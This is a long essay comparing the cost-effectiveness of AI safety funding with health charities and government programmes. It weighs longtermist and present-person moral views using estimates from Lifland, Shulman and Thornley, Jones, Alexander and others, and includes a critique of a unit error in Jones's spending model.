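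People who work on these risks tend to give higher figures. In February 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers in the field gave a median of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Lifland's own estimate of the probability of doom is about 35% to 40%. People who believe the risk is high are more likely to work on it, so insiders' estimates alone aren't enough to establish how large it is.

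Many of these figures can't be used directly to estimate lives saved. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out that some people use "doom" to mean literal extinction while others include lesser disasters. The present-person estimate depends on how many people would die. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, guesses that an AI takeover would kill about half of the people alive in expectation, and that extinction would follow in about a quarter of cases. If he is right, someone who puts the probability of a takeover at 35% should expect AI to kill about 17% of humanity.

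The table shows what different forecasts imply for people alive today. The first cost column uses Lifland's assumption that $3 billion removes 1% of the risk. The other two use costs ten and a hundred times as high for the same reduction.

| Share of humanity that AI would kill in expectation | $3 billion removes 1% of the risk | $30 billion removes 1% | $300 billion removes 1% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
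| 0.38% | $9,900 per life | $99,000 | $990,000 |
| 1% | $3,750 | $37,500 | $375,000 |
| 10% | $375 | $3,750 | $37,500 |
| 25% | $150 | $1,500 | $15,000 |

Under Lifland's assumption, AI safety saves lives at a lower cost than a health charity that spends $4,500 per life saved if AI would kill more than about 0.8% of humanity in expectation. This threshold rises to about 8% if risk reduction costs ten times as much, and to 83% if it costs a hundred times as much. The automated forecasts could fall on either side of the 0.8% threshold. A 5% chance that AI kills one billion people is an expected loss of 0.6% of humanity, but a 5% chance that it kills everyone is an expected loss of 5%.

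AI safety could well be the best way to help people alive today, but only if the risk is high and money reduces it efficiently. Public arguments concentrate on the size of the risk. There is far less evidence about how much of that risk a billion dollars would remove, which affects the cost per life saved just as much.

Some people reject the forecasts altogether. *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* argues that these probabilities, unlike almost all other quantitative forecasts, don't come from a validated model or method. On this view, they are guesses that look like measurements, which makes them seem more authoritative than they are.

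This objection doesn't show that the risk is low, and a donor who refused to guess would still have to decide what to fund. But it weakens the case for AI safety more on the present-person view than on the longtermist one. Cost-per-life estimates for the best health charities rely on trials, so they can't easily be wrong by a factor of a hundred. When a donor compares these charities with a much more uncertain option and picks the highest estimate, the uncertain option may come first only because someone has overestimated it. An error of this size matters less to a longtermist if the future is as large as Greaves and MacAskill suppose.

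### Diminishing returns and an ageing population

The estimates above are averages, but a donor needs to know how much good the next dollar will do. Early money in a field usually pays for the best projects. A reader of Lifland's comparison guessed that the first billion dollars spent on existential risk would be very cost-effective, and that later donations would do 10 to 100 times less good per dollar. If so, saving a life through AI safety would cost between $3,750 and $37,500 instead of $375. The lower figure is about what the best health charities spend to save a life, and the higher one is far more.

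Lifland thought this plausible but not obvious for AI, because the field was so undeveloped that there might be no easy projects to use up first. The reader's best guess was that returns are roughly logarithmic, meaning each doubling of total spending buys about the same reduction in risk. The good done by an extra dollar is then inversely proportional to total spending. Philanthropic spending on AI safety is on course to more than triple between 2025 and 2026. If annual spending is the right measure and $375 per life was correct for 2025, the cost per life in 2026 would be about $1,200.

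The decline might be smaller, because researchers can now study powerful AI systems that didn't exist a few years ago. It might also be larger, because when talent is scarce, extra money partly goes on competing for the same people. The field's leaders who met in early 2026 broadly agreed that a shortage of talent, not money, was holding AI safety back.

Major funders don't act as if AI safety were the best buy on every moral view. Manifund describes Coefficient Giving as by far the biggest funder of AI safety, but AI safety is one of about a dozen causes Coefficient Giving supports. In August 2026, it made its largest grant yet to the Against Malaria Foundation. This might reflect doubts about which moral view is correct, or a belief that extra money for AI safety would now achieve less.

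Only people alive today count on the present-person view, and their number shrinks as they grow older and die. This matters for any estimate that multiplies a century's risk by today's population. Suppose people are spread evenly between the ages of 0 and 80, and everyone dies at 80. If AI killed everyone 25 years from now, 69% of the people alive today would still be alive, and they would lose 47% as many life-years as today's population would lose if it happened now. After 50 years, these figures fall to 38% and 14%.

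If the risk is the same in every year of the century, lowering it throughout saves only 40% as many of today's people as simple multiplication suggests, and 27% as many life-years. This raises Lifland's estimate from $375 per life to about $940. If the whole risk falls within the next ten years, the figures are 94% of the lives and 88% of the life-years. The case for AI safety based on people alive today is therefore much stronger for someone who expects dangerous AI soon, but it supports a narrower range of work, since only work that takes effect before the danger arrives can help.

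Lewis notes that the value to living people would be higher if some survivors could enjoy extremely long lives.

### When high risk shortens the future

High estimates of risk strengthen the case for AI safety on the present-person view, but they can weaken it on the longtermist view. *High risk, low reward*, by the philosopher David Thorstad, makes this point using Ord's simple model, in which every century has the same value and the same risk of extinction. In this model, removing all of this century's risk is worth exactly one century, whether the risk is high or low, and removing 1% of it is worth 1% of a century.

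This brings the two moral views much closer together. If eight billion people are always alive, a century contains 800 billion life-years, so removing 1% of this century's risk is worth 8 billion life-years. If that risk is 20%, the same reduction saves about 0.5 billion life-years for people alive today, using Lewis's figure of 247 billion life-years for the present generation. The longtermist value is then only about 16 times the present-person value. By contrast, on Greaves and MacAskill's most restricted estimate, the future contains 12,500 times as many lives as the present.

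AI safety can still be more cost-effective than bednets on both views. Suppose AI accounts for half of a 20% risk per century, and $3 billion removes 1% of AI's share. AI safety then costs about $12 per life-year on the present-person view and $0.75 on the longtermist view, compared with about $90 for bednets. But if the same reduction cost $300 billion, AI safety would cost $75 per life-year even on the longtermist view, only slightly less than bednets.

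*High risk, low reward* tries several ways to restore the enormous value that longtermists expect. Suppose the next century is worth twice as much as this one, the century after that three times as much, and so on. Removing all of this century's risk is then worth 1/r times as much as this century, where r is the risk per century. At a risk of 20%, that is only five times as much. If value grows with the square of time instead, it is 45 times as much. Thorstad also considers an action that lowers the risk in every future century by a tenth. At a risk of 20%, that action is worth only five-ninths as much as this century.

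The most promising way to restore the value is to suppose that humanity is in a "time of perils", when the risk is high but will fall to a very low level if humanity survives. If the risk is 20% this century and 0.1% in every later one, removing a given share of this century's risk is worth 200 times as much as in the simple model. An AI safety advocate might argue that a well-designed superintelligence would protect humanity from later dangers. Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall so far and stay there. It would have to stay low for an extremely long time, so this claim requires much more evidence than the claim that AI is dangerous today.

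Thorstad, in a post also titled *High Risk, Low Reward*, argues that people who make alarming predictions may be helping their opponents. His argument applies to advocates who cite a high risk to persuade people with the present-person view and an astronomically large future to persuade longtermists. They can consistently do both only if they believe the risk will fall sharply. Someone who expects the risk to stay high should make a far more modest longtermist case.

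### Whether extinction is special

Longtermists usually think that killing everyone is far worse than killing 99% of people, because only extinction prevents all later generations from existing. On the present-person view, the only difference is the deaths of the remaining 1%. In a 2025 book chapter, Gustav Alexandrie and Maya Eden accept that future lives count equally and that most lives lie in the future, but they challenge the longtermist assumption that the population will recover from any disaster short of extinction. They point out that two of the three standard economic models of fertility don't support it.

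In the first model, social norms determine how many children people have. If a disaster kills half of humanity, the survivors have families of the usual size, so the population stays half as large as it would otherwise have been. In the second model, which follows Thomas Malthus, natural resources limit the population. After the same disaster, each survivor would have more resources, so people would have more children until the population returned to its previous limit. But permanently increasing the supply of resources would then permanently increase the population, so projects that do this would compete with preventing extinction.

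The third model treats having children as an economic choice. After a disaster, workers are scarce, so wages rise. Parents can afford more children, but they also give up more earnings for the time they spend raising them. In Alexandrie and Eden's calculations, the second effect outweighs the first after large disasters, so the population eventually falls even further below its original path. They present this only as a possibility.

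Their most general result concerns disasters that destroy people and capital in equal proportion. If a nuclear war kills half humanity and destroys half its factories, homes and machines, each survivor has as much capital as before. Wages stay the same, and so do people's reasons for having children. Unless natural resources limit the population, it remains half as large as it would have been. The war therefore prevents half as many future lives as extinction would.

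If this is right, a longtermist should judge such disasters by the share of people they kill, just as someone with the present-person view does. The two views would then agree more, but they wouldn't agree that extinction deserves special priority. On both views, a project that prevented smaller AI catastrophes could rank above one that prevented extinction. The views would also disagree less about refuges, because saving a few thousand people would do little for the long-term future if the population never recovered.

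Alexandrie and Eden also describe an intervention that might compete with preventing extinction. Saving a life with bednets costs about $5,000, and giving that person an average share of the world's capital costs another $40,000. If the resulting increase in population is permanent and the future contains 10^24 lives, $100 spent this way adds about 275 billion future lives. Greaves and MacAskill's cautious estimate for AI safety is a trillion lives per $100, less than four times as many. Alexandrie and Eden don't recommend acting on this calculation, because it assumes that one model of fertility will hold forever.

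Their broader comparison also assumes that policymakers already divide money between risks in the way that saves the most people alive today. If governments neglect AI risk, the next dollar spent on it could do an unusual amount of good on both views. The fertility models are least convincing after the most extreme disasters. A few thousand survivors with a whole planet's resources would live in an economy very unlike the modern ones these models describe, and might well have large families. If they did, a refuge could still be worth far more to a longtermist than to someone who counts only people alive today.

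## How much governments should spend to protect their own citizens

Governments routinely pay far more to save a life than the best charities do. Advocates of AI safety spending can therefore argue that it is more cost-effective than much of what governments already fund, even if only the benefits to living citizens count. This is a more modest claim than that it is more cost-effective than bednets.

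This claim only requires AI safety to pass a threshold, so agreement between moral views is much less surprising. If the scores two views give to options have a correlation of 0.5, an option that scores four standard deviations above average on one view has about a 99% chance of scoring above average on the other.

### The value of a statistical life

The value of a statistical life is the amount that people would jointly pay to prevent one expected death. Suppose 10,000 people each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying from some hazard this year, so on average it will kill one of them. If each would pay $1,420 to remove the hazard, together they would pay $14.2 million, which is the current value in the US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021). The value for 2012 was $9.1 million. Economists estimate this value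 by asking people what they would pay, or by measuring how much extra people earn in dangerous jobs.

At $14.2 million per life, $1 billion of public spending has to save about 70 Americans. Lowering the risk of death for each of 330 million people by 1 in 4.7 million would do so. To match the best health charities, $1 billion would have to lower the risk of extinction by about 1 in 36,000, a reduction roughly 130 times as large.

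Greaves and MacAskill cautiously estimate that spending $1 billion on AI safety would cut the risk by 1 in 100,000, which falls between these two thresholds. That spending would be less cost-effective than bednets, but it would save 3,300 American lives in expectation. Those lives are worth $47 billion at the official value, before any discount for delay.

### A $400 billion programme

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley (2024) apply this method to nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people, and take most of their risk estimates from Ord. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at 10% from AI and 3% from an engineered pandemic, and the chance of a full-scale nuclear war at 5%. If these risks are independent, the chance of at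 least one catastrophe is about 17% over the century, or 1.85% per decade at a constant rate. The average American would then have about a 1% chance of dying in one during the next ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

Shulman and Thornley propose a ten-year programme to reduce these risks:

| Part of the programme | Cost over ten years |
| --- | --- |
| Vaccines, protective equipment and other biodefence | $176.4 billion |
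| A network that monitors water and wastewater for new pathogens | $122.4 billion |
| A larger budget for the Biological Weapons Convention | $0.8 billion |
| Measures against nuclear war | Up to $10 billion |
| AI safety research and governance | Up to $10 billion |

The total is about $320 billion, which they round up to $400 billion. They assume that the programme would lower the risk of a catastrophe over the decade by at least 0.1 percentage points, but they don't derive this number. They ask readers to imagine a huge set of worlds that fit our evidence about this one, and claim that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000 of them.

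Reducing the risk by 0.1 percentage points would save about 181,500 Americans in expectation. Shulman and Thornley value each life at $7 million, the bottom of the range that the Department of Transportation used in 2021, for a total of $1.27 trillion. They assume that the government pays the full cost at the start and that the benefit comes only after ten years. Discounting at 7% a year, the highest rate they found in federal guidance, leaves $646 billion. About 80% of the life-years would go to Americans alive today, so the programme is worth $517 billion to them, which is more than its $400 billion cost.

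These inputs are deliberately cautious. Shulman and Thornley think 0.5 points is a better estimate of the risk reduction, which raises the benefit-cost ratio above 5. If they also value each life at $11.8 million and discount at 3%, the ratio is over 20.

The result depends most on how much of the risk the programme removes. With the cautious inputs, and counting only Americans alive today, the programme breaks even if it lowers the decade's risk by 0.077 percentage points, or about 4% of the total. If Ord's estimates are ten times too high, it would have to remove about 42% of the risk to break even.

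Biological threats account for about 94% of the programme's cost, and AI for about 3%. Shulman and Thornley can defend the biological part without forecasting anything unprecedented. By one estimate, COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, and pandemics that bad have occurred about once a century. Lowering their annual probability from 1% to 0.8% would be worth $32 billion a year, slightly more than the biological measures cost. There is no such record for AI catastrophes, but the programme as a whole could pass the test even if its AI component achieved nothing.

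The AI component probably justifies its cost by itself if Ord is right about AI risk. On the same cautious inputs, spending $10 billion breaks even if it lowers the decade's risk by about 1 in 65,000, which is only 0.15% of the AI risk that Ord's figure implies for a decade. If the risk is 0.1% over the century, as in Greaves and MacAskill's cautious estimate, the spending would have to remove about 15% of the decade's AI risk to break even.

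### Why longtermists might prefer this argument

Shulman and Thornley believe that the usual longtermist argument implies policies that voters would reject. If the loss of future generations would be overwhelmingly bad, a government should accept enormous costs for tiny reductions in existential risk. It might cut pensions and medical care to pay researchers large salaries not to develop risky technologies. Cost-benefit analysis, by contrast, starts from what citizens are willing to pay, and American agencies have had to use it for major regulations since the Reagan administration.

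One could reply that a government could give future generations some weight without letting their interests override everything else, and so spend somewhat more than cost-benefit analysis recommends. The argument is therefore an objection to strong longtermism as a basis for policy, but not to milder forms.

Shulman and Thornley also claim that a policy based on cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much as a strongly longtermist one. They argue that many of the best ways to reduce existential risk also save many lives soon, so a government that follows cost-benefit analysis would already fund them, and that further measures achieve less once those are in place.

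In one example, an engineered pathogen has a 10% chance of infecting more than 1,000 people, and a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe if it does, for an overall risk of 1%. Safer research would halve the first probability, and early detection would halve the second. Either measure alone would reduce the overall risk by half a percentage point, but once one is in place, the other would reduce it by only a quarter of a point.

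This reasoning makes diminishing returns plausible, but it doesn't show how steep they are. Shulman and Thornley illustrate the agreement with a graph that resembles Lewis's scatterplot, with lives saved per dollar on one axis and existential risk reduction per dollar on the other. They say the graph is not to scale and the positions of the dots are provisional. Longtermists would also welcome the conclusion "almost as much", because they would give up very little by accepting a policy that voters could support. So that conclusion needs better evidence than the claim that governments spend too little does.

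They do name options on which the two policies differ. Ord thinks a full-scale nuclear war is about fifty times as likely as an existential catastrophe caused by nuclear war. Preventing nuclear war is therefore a higher priority for a government that wants to save its citizens than for a strict longtermist, who would move some of the money to AI and pandemics.

### Who should pay for refuges?

The moral views differ more over refuges. Shulman and Thornley call refuges "pure longtermist goods", which improve humanity's long-term prospects without doing much for people alive today. They propose funding refuges through altruistic willingness to pay, the amount that citizens would give up to uphold their moral commitments. If Americans would contribute an average of $5 each per year, the government could spend $1.65 billion annually on refuges.

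A rough calculation shows why refuges need this separate source of support. Suppose the government spends $16.5 billion over ten years on refuges for 5,000 Americans, and the chance of a global catastrophe is 1.85%. Even if a catastrophe would otherwise kill all 5,000, the refuges would save only about 93 of them in expectation. At $14.2 million each, those lives are worth $1.3 billion, about a thirteenth of the cost. But if the refuges lowered the risk of extinction by only 1 in 100,000, then on Greaves and MacAskill's most restricted estimate of the number of future lives, they would preserve a billion lives in expectation, at less than $17 each.

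Governments have counted moral commitments before. When the US Department of Justice assessed a rule on disabled access, it included what people who don't use wheelchairs would pay to make buildings accessible to those who do. Shulman and Thornley also expect longtermist arguments to persuade more people. In one survey, 23% of respondents judged human extinction uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. The share was 50% among those prompted to consider the long-term consequences, and 77% among those asked to suppose that future life would be much better than life today.

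The proposal allows for the disagreement between the moral views. If every citizen held the present-person view, they would pay nothing for refuges on behalf of future generations, and the budget for that purpose would be zero. Shulman and Thornley want longtermists not to ask governments, even in private, to spend more than citizens are willing to pay, though longtermists could still try to change citizens' minds. This is a real concession, of the kind one would expect from people who had scored their options on both views.

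They are less convincing when they suggest that $1.65 billion a year would achieve nearly as much as a longtermist budget for refuges, since they don't estimate what either budget would achieve. Refuges may also protect people better from pandemics and nuclear winter than from a hostile AI, which could look for survivors.

### Jones's model

The economist Charles Jones reaches a similar conclusion by a different method in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). He notes that the United States gave up about 4% of GDP in response to COVID-19, which had a mortality rate of around 0.3%, and that many experts think the risk from AI is at least that large. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head.

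In his model, a typical person divides her income between consumption, c, and reducing AI risk, x. The risk arrives once, at the end of a period that lasts ten years in the baseline. She chooses x to maximise

u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × βV

Here u(c) is the satisfaction she gets from consumption, δ(x) is the probability of extinction, V is the value of her remaining life if she survives, and β discounts that value because it lies in the future. She should keep spending until the last dollar reduces her satisfaction now by as much as it raises the expected discounted value of her remaining life.

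The probability of extinction falls as she spends more:

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

In Jones's model, δ₀ is the risk with no spending, φ is the share of that risk that spending can remove, and α measures how effective the spending is. In the baseline, δ₀ is 1% and φ is one half. Jones sets α so that spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of the avoidable risk. He gives future generations no weight.

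With these inputs, Jones finds that the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Giving weight to a future population the size of today's raises the figure to 29.5%. Because the inputs are uncertain, he also ran 10 million simulations with different values. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. In about 65% of the simulations, the best policy was to spend at least 1%. In 33%, it was to spend nothing, typically because the risk was very low or spending did little to reduce it. In an interview with Gilson (2026), Jones recommended spending at least 1% of GDP, or more than $310 billion a year.

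### One year's cost or ten?

The baseline result doesn't fit Jones's own figures. He calculates that removing all of the avoidable risk would be worth about 60% of one year's GDP. But spending 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years adds up to 158% of one year's GDP, more than two and a half times that value, and it removes only two-thirds of the avoidable risk.

GDP per person is about $86,000, so the average person would give up about $136,000 over the decade to lower her chance of dying by a third of a percentage point. At $10 million per life, that reduction is worth only about $33,000.

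The cause seems to be a mistake in the units. The model counts ten years of spending when it calculates how far the risk falls, but only one year of lost consumption when it calculates the cost. Counting the cost for all ten years has the same effect on the answer as dividing δ₀ by ten. The table varies δ₀ and keeps the other inputs at their baseline values. The first three results in the middle column are Jones's, and the rest are new calculations from his equations.

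| Risk with no spending (δ₀) | Best annual share of GDP, as published | Best annual share, with ten years of cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 15.8% | 0% |
| 2% | 23.2% | 0% |
| 5% | 32.6% | 8.3% |
| 10% | 39.5% | 15.8% |

With the full cost included, spending is worthwhile only if the risk exceeds about 2.4%. Jones's simulations use the same equation, so their 8.1% average is probably much too high as well. The correction matters less to someone who accepts the survey of AI researchers he cites, where the median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question.

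It also matters less if early spending reduces the risk by more than Jones assumes. Under his baseline, $3 billion removes about 0.003% of the risk. Lifland assumed in his estimate for AI safety that the same sum removes 1%, about 300 times as much. Jones also gives a simpler calculation in which raising spending by 1% always lowers the risk by 0.01% of its current level, which implies that early spending is very effective. He gets 1.8% of GDP from this calculation, or about 0.18% a year if the cost is spread over ten years. For the United States, that is still around $56 billion a year, about thirty times what philanthropists expect to spend on AI safety in 2026.

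So the case for more spending may well still hold, but it depends on how much risk each dollar removes, and there is little evidence about that. One reader asked for an estimate of this in the comments on *ai safety remains underfunded by more than 3 ooms*, a forum post whose title means that the field needs over a thousand times more money. The reader also noted that many people who try to reduce AI risk accuse one another of increasing it. If some of those accusations are right, part of the spending increases the risk.

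### What governments pay to stop asteroids

Two economists published comments on Jones's work. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, calls his core conclusion "incontrovertible" but doubts that the value of a statistical life describes what societies will pay to avoid extinction. She compares AI with asteroids, which can also threaten everyone at once. She roughly estimates that the United States has spent about $3 billion on deflecting asteroids and has lowered the risk of one wiping out its population by 1.2 in 100,000 over ten years. This implies a value of about $0.75 million per American life, a tenth of the $7.5 million implied by Jones's ten-year horizon.

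Low spending on asteroid defence could mean that people think extinction is less bad than the sum of the individual deaths, though that belief is inconsistent with the present-person view. Chevalier's other explanation is that the public finds small probabilities hard to judge. In a 2023 poll, 60% of American adults wanted asteroid defence to be a top priority for NASA, which suggests that they don't consider extinction unimportant. If governments underspend on every risk of this kind, their asteroid budgets are an example of that mistake and can't be used as evidence that low spending is right.

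*The Paradox of Doom* (2025) offers another explanation for low spending. In its model, a higher risk of extinction makes people more impatient, because they are less likely to live to enjoy the returns on long-term investments, including those in preventing extinction. For example, someone who would otherwise live 40 more years but faces a 2% annual risk of extinction can expect only about 28. Surviving an AI catastrophe is worth less to her if something else is likely to kill her soon afterwards.

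Chevalier also worries about free-riding. If one country pays for alignment research, the others benefit without contributing. Shulman and Thornley partly answer this, since their programme is worth its cost to Americans even if no other country pays anything. But Chevalier points out that other countries might respond to American limits on AI by taking more risks themselves, in which case the limits would reduce the risk by less than expected.

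In his *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, Danial Lashkari of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York questions the risk estimates and asks what the spending would achieve. He lists biases that could affect the survey of AI researchers, such as the framing of its questions, and quotes a critic who objects that effective altruists funded and worded it. He also notes that many proposals for reducing AI risk would affect the development of AI itself. Any benefits of AI that people gave up as a result would count against those proposals, but Jones's model leaves them out. Models of when to launch superintelligence address that trade-off directly.

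### Too little spending or the best use of money?

A government can spend too little on AI safety even if a better use for the money exists. Shulman and Thornley's $400 billion programme would save at least five million people worldwide in expectation if it lowered the risk by 0.1 percentage points, which is at most $80,000 per life. With their preferred estimate of 0.5 points, it is $16,000. The US government will pay $14.2 million to save an American, so the programme is easily worth funding by that standard. But bednets save a life for about $5,500, so the best charities are still a better use of the money on the present-person view.

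The two tests give different results because they count different people. The present-person view gives every living person equal weight, while a government that counts only its own citizens gets almost nothing from bednets in Africa. The AI component might pass both tests. Its $10 billion would match bednets if it removed about 3.5% of the AI risk that Ord's figure implies for the decade. Shulman and Thornley don't say how much of the total reduction they expect from AI safety.

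Their argument therefore supports spending more on AI safety if the estimates of risk and effectiveness are roughly right, but it doesn't show that AI safety is a donor's best way to help people alive today. Nor does it show that AI safety is the best public investment, because other neglected programmes may also save citizens for far less than $14.2 million each.

### Whether the authors' sympathies matter

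Shulman and Thornley have longtermist connections. Shulman advised Open Philanthropy, the funder now called Coefficient Giving, and Thornley was at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute. They wrote their chapter for *Essays on Longtermism*, and part of the chapter advises longtermists on political strategy. They had good reason to hope that ordinary cost-benefit analysis would support work that longtermists already favoured.

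This doesn't matter for the parts of their argument that anyone can check, such as the value of a statistical life, the discount rate and the multiplication. They also chose cautious values for most of these inputs. It matters more for the claim that the programme would reduce the risk by 0.1 or 0.5 percentage points, which rests mostly on their judgement. A reader who distrusts that judgement can substitute a lower number and see whether the programme still breaks even.

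Jones's work is a better test of whether people without longtermist commitments reach the same conclusion. He came to the question from research on economic growth and the value of life, and Gilson reports that he doesn't think an AI catastrophe is almost inevitable. In earlier work he found that it could be worth accepting fairly large existential risks from AI if AI also made people live longer. But his support isn't fully independent, because he cites Shulman and Thornley, thanks Ord for comments, and also relies on other people's estimates of AI risk. The apparent mistake in his model is also a reminder that a result can be wrong even when its author had no obvious reason to want it.

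## Arguing for AI safety without longtermism

Shulman and Thornley want longtermists to rely on cost-benefit analysis when dealing with governments. The blogger Scott Alexander gave similar advice about dealing with the public. In *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”* (2022), he complained that discussions of AI risk often begin by asking people to care about their descendants in the year 30,000 as much as themselves. He thought it was much simpler to argue that, for anyone under about 50, AI that doesn't share human goals "might kill you and everyone you know". In support, he cited a report that gave a 10% chance of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did, by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052.

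The essay claims that longtermism and "thoughtful short-termism" rarely lead to different recommendations in practice. It also advises leaving longtermism out when discussing existential risk with anyone who isn't a philosopher. Only the claim can be a case of suspicious convergence. Its truth doesn't depend on whether the public likes the argument, and the advice could be good even if the claim is false, because an argument can win supporters whose priorities differ from the speaker's.

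### Does longtermism change what people do?

Alexander allows some exceptions. Longtermists might fund work that raises economic growth by 0.01% a year, which adds up over centuries, or work that gradually improves society's values. But he rarely saw them do this unless the work also had short-term effects. Most of them expected AI either to end civilisation or to solve its problems within a century, so they wanted much the same things as anyone planning carefully for the next hundred years. Someone who plans that far ahead doesn't hold the present-person view, though, since almost everyone alive in 2122 will have been born after Alexander wrote.

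Alexander also compares costs. If seven billion people are alive, lowering the chance of extinction by one in a million saves 7,000 of them in expectation. The kind of charities GiveWell recommends could save as many for about $30 million. He thinks spending $30 million on existential risk would probably reduce it by much more than one in a million, so both moral views would favour spending the money that way.

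The estimates in earlier sections differ on whether $30 million lowers the risk enough, which would take a reduction of 1 in 1 million. On Lifland's assumption for AI, it lowers the risk by 1 in 100,000, ten times what is needed. It falls short on Greaves and MacAskill's cautious figures, which give about 1 in 3.3 million, and on Shulman and Thornley's preferred estimate for their whole programme, which gives about 1 in 2.7 million. Alexander's factual claim therefore depends on how much risk a dollar removes, and he gives no evidence about that. Lifland later tested the same idea with numbers and was doubtful.

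The journalist Matthew Yglesias defended a similar position in Slow Boring's *What's long-term about "longtermism"?* (2022). He imagines someone studying bednets who discovers a new malaria parasite that will probably wipe out humanity within the lifetimes of people now alive. This person would need to convince others that the parasite was real, but wouldn't need to teach them the philosophy that led to the bednet research. Yglesias thinks AI is similar, because the controversial claim is that extinction is likely soon, and almost anyone who accepted that claim would agree that we should try hard to prevent extinction.

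Trying hard to prevent something doesn't require ranking it first, but Yglesias argues that ranking matters less than people think. He wrote five columns a week and had little more to say about AI, so writing about other subjects took almost nothing away from AI safety. This argument is stronger for a columnist's time than for money. His newsletter gave 10% of its subscription revenue to a GiveWell fund, and the same dollars could have paid for AI safety research. He adds that he has never seen anyone claim to be $75 million short of a plan that would probably avert extinction. But the case for AI safety spending doesn't need such a plan, because even a small reduction in a large risk saves many people in expectation.

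Readers of Alexander's essay suggested options on which the views differ. One found it suspicious that caring about all future generations as well would not change someone's priorities. The reader's examples included refuges, which look far less attractive to someone who ignores those generations. Another reader observed that longtermists need the risk to fall and stay low permanently, while someone concerned with their own lifetime only needs it to stay low until they die. Longtermists might therefore put more effort into lasting international institutions.

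Alexander's advice replaces a disagreement about philosophy with one about facts. He considers this an advantage because people then argue about whether they are likely to die soon, not about the year 30,000. But one reader who had worked on AI risk for years thought the factual question was harder to argue in public. For a longtermist, a risk of 1 in 1,000 over 30 years is enough to make AI extremely important. The warning about "you and everyone you know" works only if the risk is at least 1%, and perhaps tens of percent. The reader considered the published arguments for such high figures brittle. His own estimate came from a feeling he had developed through his work, so he could offer the public little evidence beyond his word.

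### Ten weak arguments for agreement

*Convergence thesis between longtermism and neartermism*, a forum post from around the same time, lists ten arguments for expecting the two views to agree, and describes all of them as weak. By neartermism it means any view that isn't longtermist. The post tries to show only that it wouldn't be "surprising and suspicious", in Lewis's phrase, if the two views recommended the same actions.

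One of the better arguments is that the same dangers threaten both present and future people. Ord estimates the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at about one in six. If the risk is constant and such a catastrophe kills everyone, each person's annual chance of dying in one is about 1 in 600. The post compares this with about 1 in 19,000 for malaria and 1 in 38,000 for a road accident in the UK.

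The comparison exaggerates the difference. A reader pointed out that Ord's figure includes catastrophes that leave survivors, such as a collapse from which civilisation never recovers. The malaria figure is an average for the whole world, including countries without malaria. On the figures used earlier, a bednet lowers its recipient's chance of dying by 1 in 1,600, which is twelve times that average. Another reader accepted that the risks might be as large as Ord says, but doubted that anyone could reduce them cheaply enough to compete with bednets if only present lives count.

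A second argument is that a plan for the next hundred years might resemble one for the next trillion. In the post's thought experiment, readers make the best plan they can for the next trillion years, then for the next hundred billion, and so on down to a century. The plan hardly changes for most of these steps. Long-term planners also rarely set detailed goals more than 10 to 25 years ahead, a period well within the lifetimes of most people alive today.

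But a plan that stays the same across many very long time horizons can still change when only living people count. For example, the earlier comparison of AI safety with bednets had the same result for a large future and a vast one, but the result could be reversed when only living people counted. A reader of *Convergence thesis between longtermism and neartermism* also objected that two people who both plan for the next 25 years can want to achieve different things by then.

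The post's argument from politics is stronger. The author had worked with politicians who thought little beyond their next two years in office, and the UK's national risk register also covered only two years. If governments neglect even the next few decades, there may be cheap ways to protect people that both longtermists and their critics would support. This resembles Shulman and Thornley's case for more public spending, and it supports the same modest conclusion. As a reader replied, the argument shows that the best ways to help people over the next few decades may differ from what governments usually do. Those ways could still differ from the best ways to help people in the far future.

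The post's author admitted that the case "does still feel a bit contrived" and that someone could collect just as many weak arguments for the opposite conclusion. One reader said that most of the post felt like motivated reasoning. When another reader rejected most of the arguments, the author suggested that they disagreed because their experiences differed. In British policy work, people worried about extinction and people worried about homelessness had formed a coalition, because both wanted the government to look further ahead.

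That experience is probably real but hard to generalise from. The author suggested that a policymaker might do the same thing on either moral view, by improving the institutions they can influence, while a programmer might have to choose between AI safety research and a well-paid job that funds other charities. This fits the statistical point that two views are more likely to share a best option when there are fewer options, since a policymaker has far fewer than a donor who can fund almost anything.

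### MacAskill's reply to Alexander

MacAskill replied in the comments on Alexander's essay around the time his own book, *What We Owe the Future*, came out. He agreed that the world should do far more to prevent global catastrophes even if everyone cared only about the next 20 years. But he doubted that longtermists and other people agree on the best thing to do. He called any such agreement "a very fragile state of affairs" that could end as more money flowed into the field or the evidence changed.

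He also warned against promoting a means instead of the goal it serves. For example, someone who wants to reduce animal suffering might tell people to eat less meat for their health. Some will then replace beef with chicken. It takes many chickens to provide as much meat as one cow, so the campaign could increase the number of animals that suffer. The people who switched acted reasonably, since the campaigner had told them to think about their health.

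MacAskill gave examples of how this could happen with AI. People who join the field to prevent extinction may overlook outcomes that kill nobody but ruin the future, such as someone using well-controlled AI to impose bad values permanently. He thinks a large share of the future's expected value is lost in this way. In another example, AI progress might slow for a decade, so that the near-term risk no longer seemed high. A longtermist would then look for the next most important problem, but people who had joined because of the near-term risk might do anything, and whoever had recruited them would get a bad reputation.

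His other example was that some recruits might become accelerationists, people who want to develop AI faster. Once they understood how powerful AI could become, they might conclude that it could give them an extremely long and happy life, and that the risk of losing control of it was small by comparison. Researchers have used models of when to build superintelligence to examine whether that conclusion follows from the present-person view.

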